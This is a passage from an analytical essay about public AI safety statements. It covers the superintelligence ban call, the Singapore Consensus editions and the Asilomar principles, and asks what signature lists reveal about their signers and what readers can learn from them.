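This statement does better on the first two tests. It names one action, and signing it would require a sacrifice from anyone whose company is trying to build superintelligence. An executive could sign the 2023 statement and carry on as before, but continuing that work would contradict this one. Most other signatories gave up almost nothing by signing. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, as a supporter. Bannon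 and Prince Harry are unlikely to have reached this position by learning from each other, and are better described as a coalition of convenience against a common opponent.

By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The institute wanted to publicize the "growing number" of experts and public figures who oppose a rush to superintelligence. But the total would grow even if opinion did not change, because more people hear about the statement each month and few ask to have their names removed.

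The first condition for lifting the ban is a broad scientific consensus, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether one exists. As with the 100 experts, the result could depend on who was invited. If an AI company organised the assessment and mostly optimists accepted its invitation, the participants could declare a consensus that superintelligence was safe. A group that opposed AI development could just as easily prevent a consensus by inviting mostly pessimists.

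### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is much more detailed than the open statements, and its contributors include people with opposed interests. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contributed to both editions, as did Tegmark, whose institute organised the call to ban superintelligence. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the second edition.

For the first edition, eight planners wrote a draft from existing research agendas, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. Song and colleagues said they designed the text to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Points were included only if people broadly agreed on them, so we can't tell from the final text how much people agreed before they met or whether they agreed more afterwards. The authors also excluded research on policy and avoided arguing over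 definitions by stating that theirs were no better than anyone else's.

This was a sensible way to produce a useful document. Under the framework, rivals should agree most easily on secondary beliefs, such as how to test a model. Tegmark and an OpenAI researcher can both want better tests, even if Tegmark hopes the results will stop OpenAI and the researcher hopes they will let it continue.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote in the second edition that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what people learn often serves everyone at "little to no competitive cost". They compared this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. That is a good reason for companies to cooperate, but it also means that a company's participation reveals little about its beliefs.

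Agreeing to one passage could have been riskier for some contributors, because it in effect criticizes their employers. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt the best practices. But people contributed as individuals, and nobody had to endorse every sentence because the text records only broad consensus.

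The clearest change between the editions is the greater prominence of societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. It was a short part of the section on control in 2025 and became one of four main areas in 2026. The 2026 edition attributes this to a growing number of incidents, which it says showed that prevention was not enough. If this was learning, participants learned from those incidents rather than from rival coalitions.

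The shift on resilience between the two editions may reflect a change in contributors rather than a change of mind. Only 36 of the 113 people named in the first edition are also named in the second. All eight original planners returned, and they would be the best people to ask whether their views on resilience had changed.

The first edition called for faster investment so that safety research could keep up with AI's capabilities. A year later, the authors reported that investment in capabilities still outpaced safety efforts. Most contributors can't be blamed much for this, since they don't control a company's budget. A better test of learning would be whether the companies on the roster now share incident reports or pay for joint research, as the document recommends.

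Some organisers avoid the problem by not claiming consensus among participants. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) followed a conference of more than 100 experts. The five organisers adopted the principles in their own name, based on what they had heard. Readers therefore know whose views these are and don't have to guess how many participants agreed.

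### What statements can do for other people

A statement can be valuable even if its signers learned nothing, because other people can learn from it. Hendrycks told Roose that even many people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". The Center for AI Safety wanted to correct this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too.

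Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers privately worry about extinction. Each would say so in public if she thought at least 20 colleagues agreed, but each believes that only five do, so all 40 stay silent. An organiser then collects their signatures in confidence and publishes them together. The number willing to speak in public rises from zero to 40 because the researchers have learned how many colleagues share their worry, not because anyone has changed their mind about AI.

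Brokers can also learn from the statement. A legislator who thought that no serious scientist feared extinction would have had to abandon that belief when Hinton and Bengio signed it. Singer and colleagues found that the statement also contributed to the creation of China's AI safety association.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, staff of the Singapore government agency that helped organise the conference make a similar case for their own document. They argue that it gives governments, particularly in Southeast Asia, a research roadmap and a common language. They wrote soon after the first edition came out, describing what they hoped it would do, and gave no example of a government that had changed its plans because of it.

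This defence works only if outsiders interpret the signatures correctly. A list of 350 names shows that at least 350 people were willing to endorse a sentence, which is important news to someone who thought only ten would. It doesn't show what share of experts agree, because nobody knows how many refused. Outsiders should also avoid counting the same people repeatedly. Six planners of the first Singapore Consensus had signed the dialogues' statements, and all six also signed the call for red lines, so a minister who receives all three documents has heard from those six people three times.

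Organisers could make these texts much more informative with little extra work by asking everyone they invite for their view beforehand, then publishing how many people on each side accepted, declined or left before the end. In the example of the 100 experts, if those who declined had also given their views, readers could see that the invited experts were evenly split before the vote of 40 to 10.
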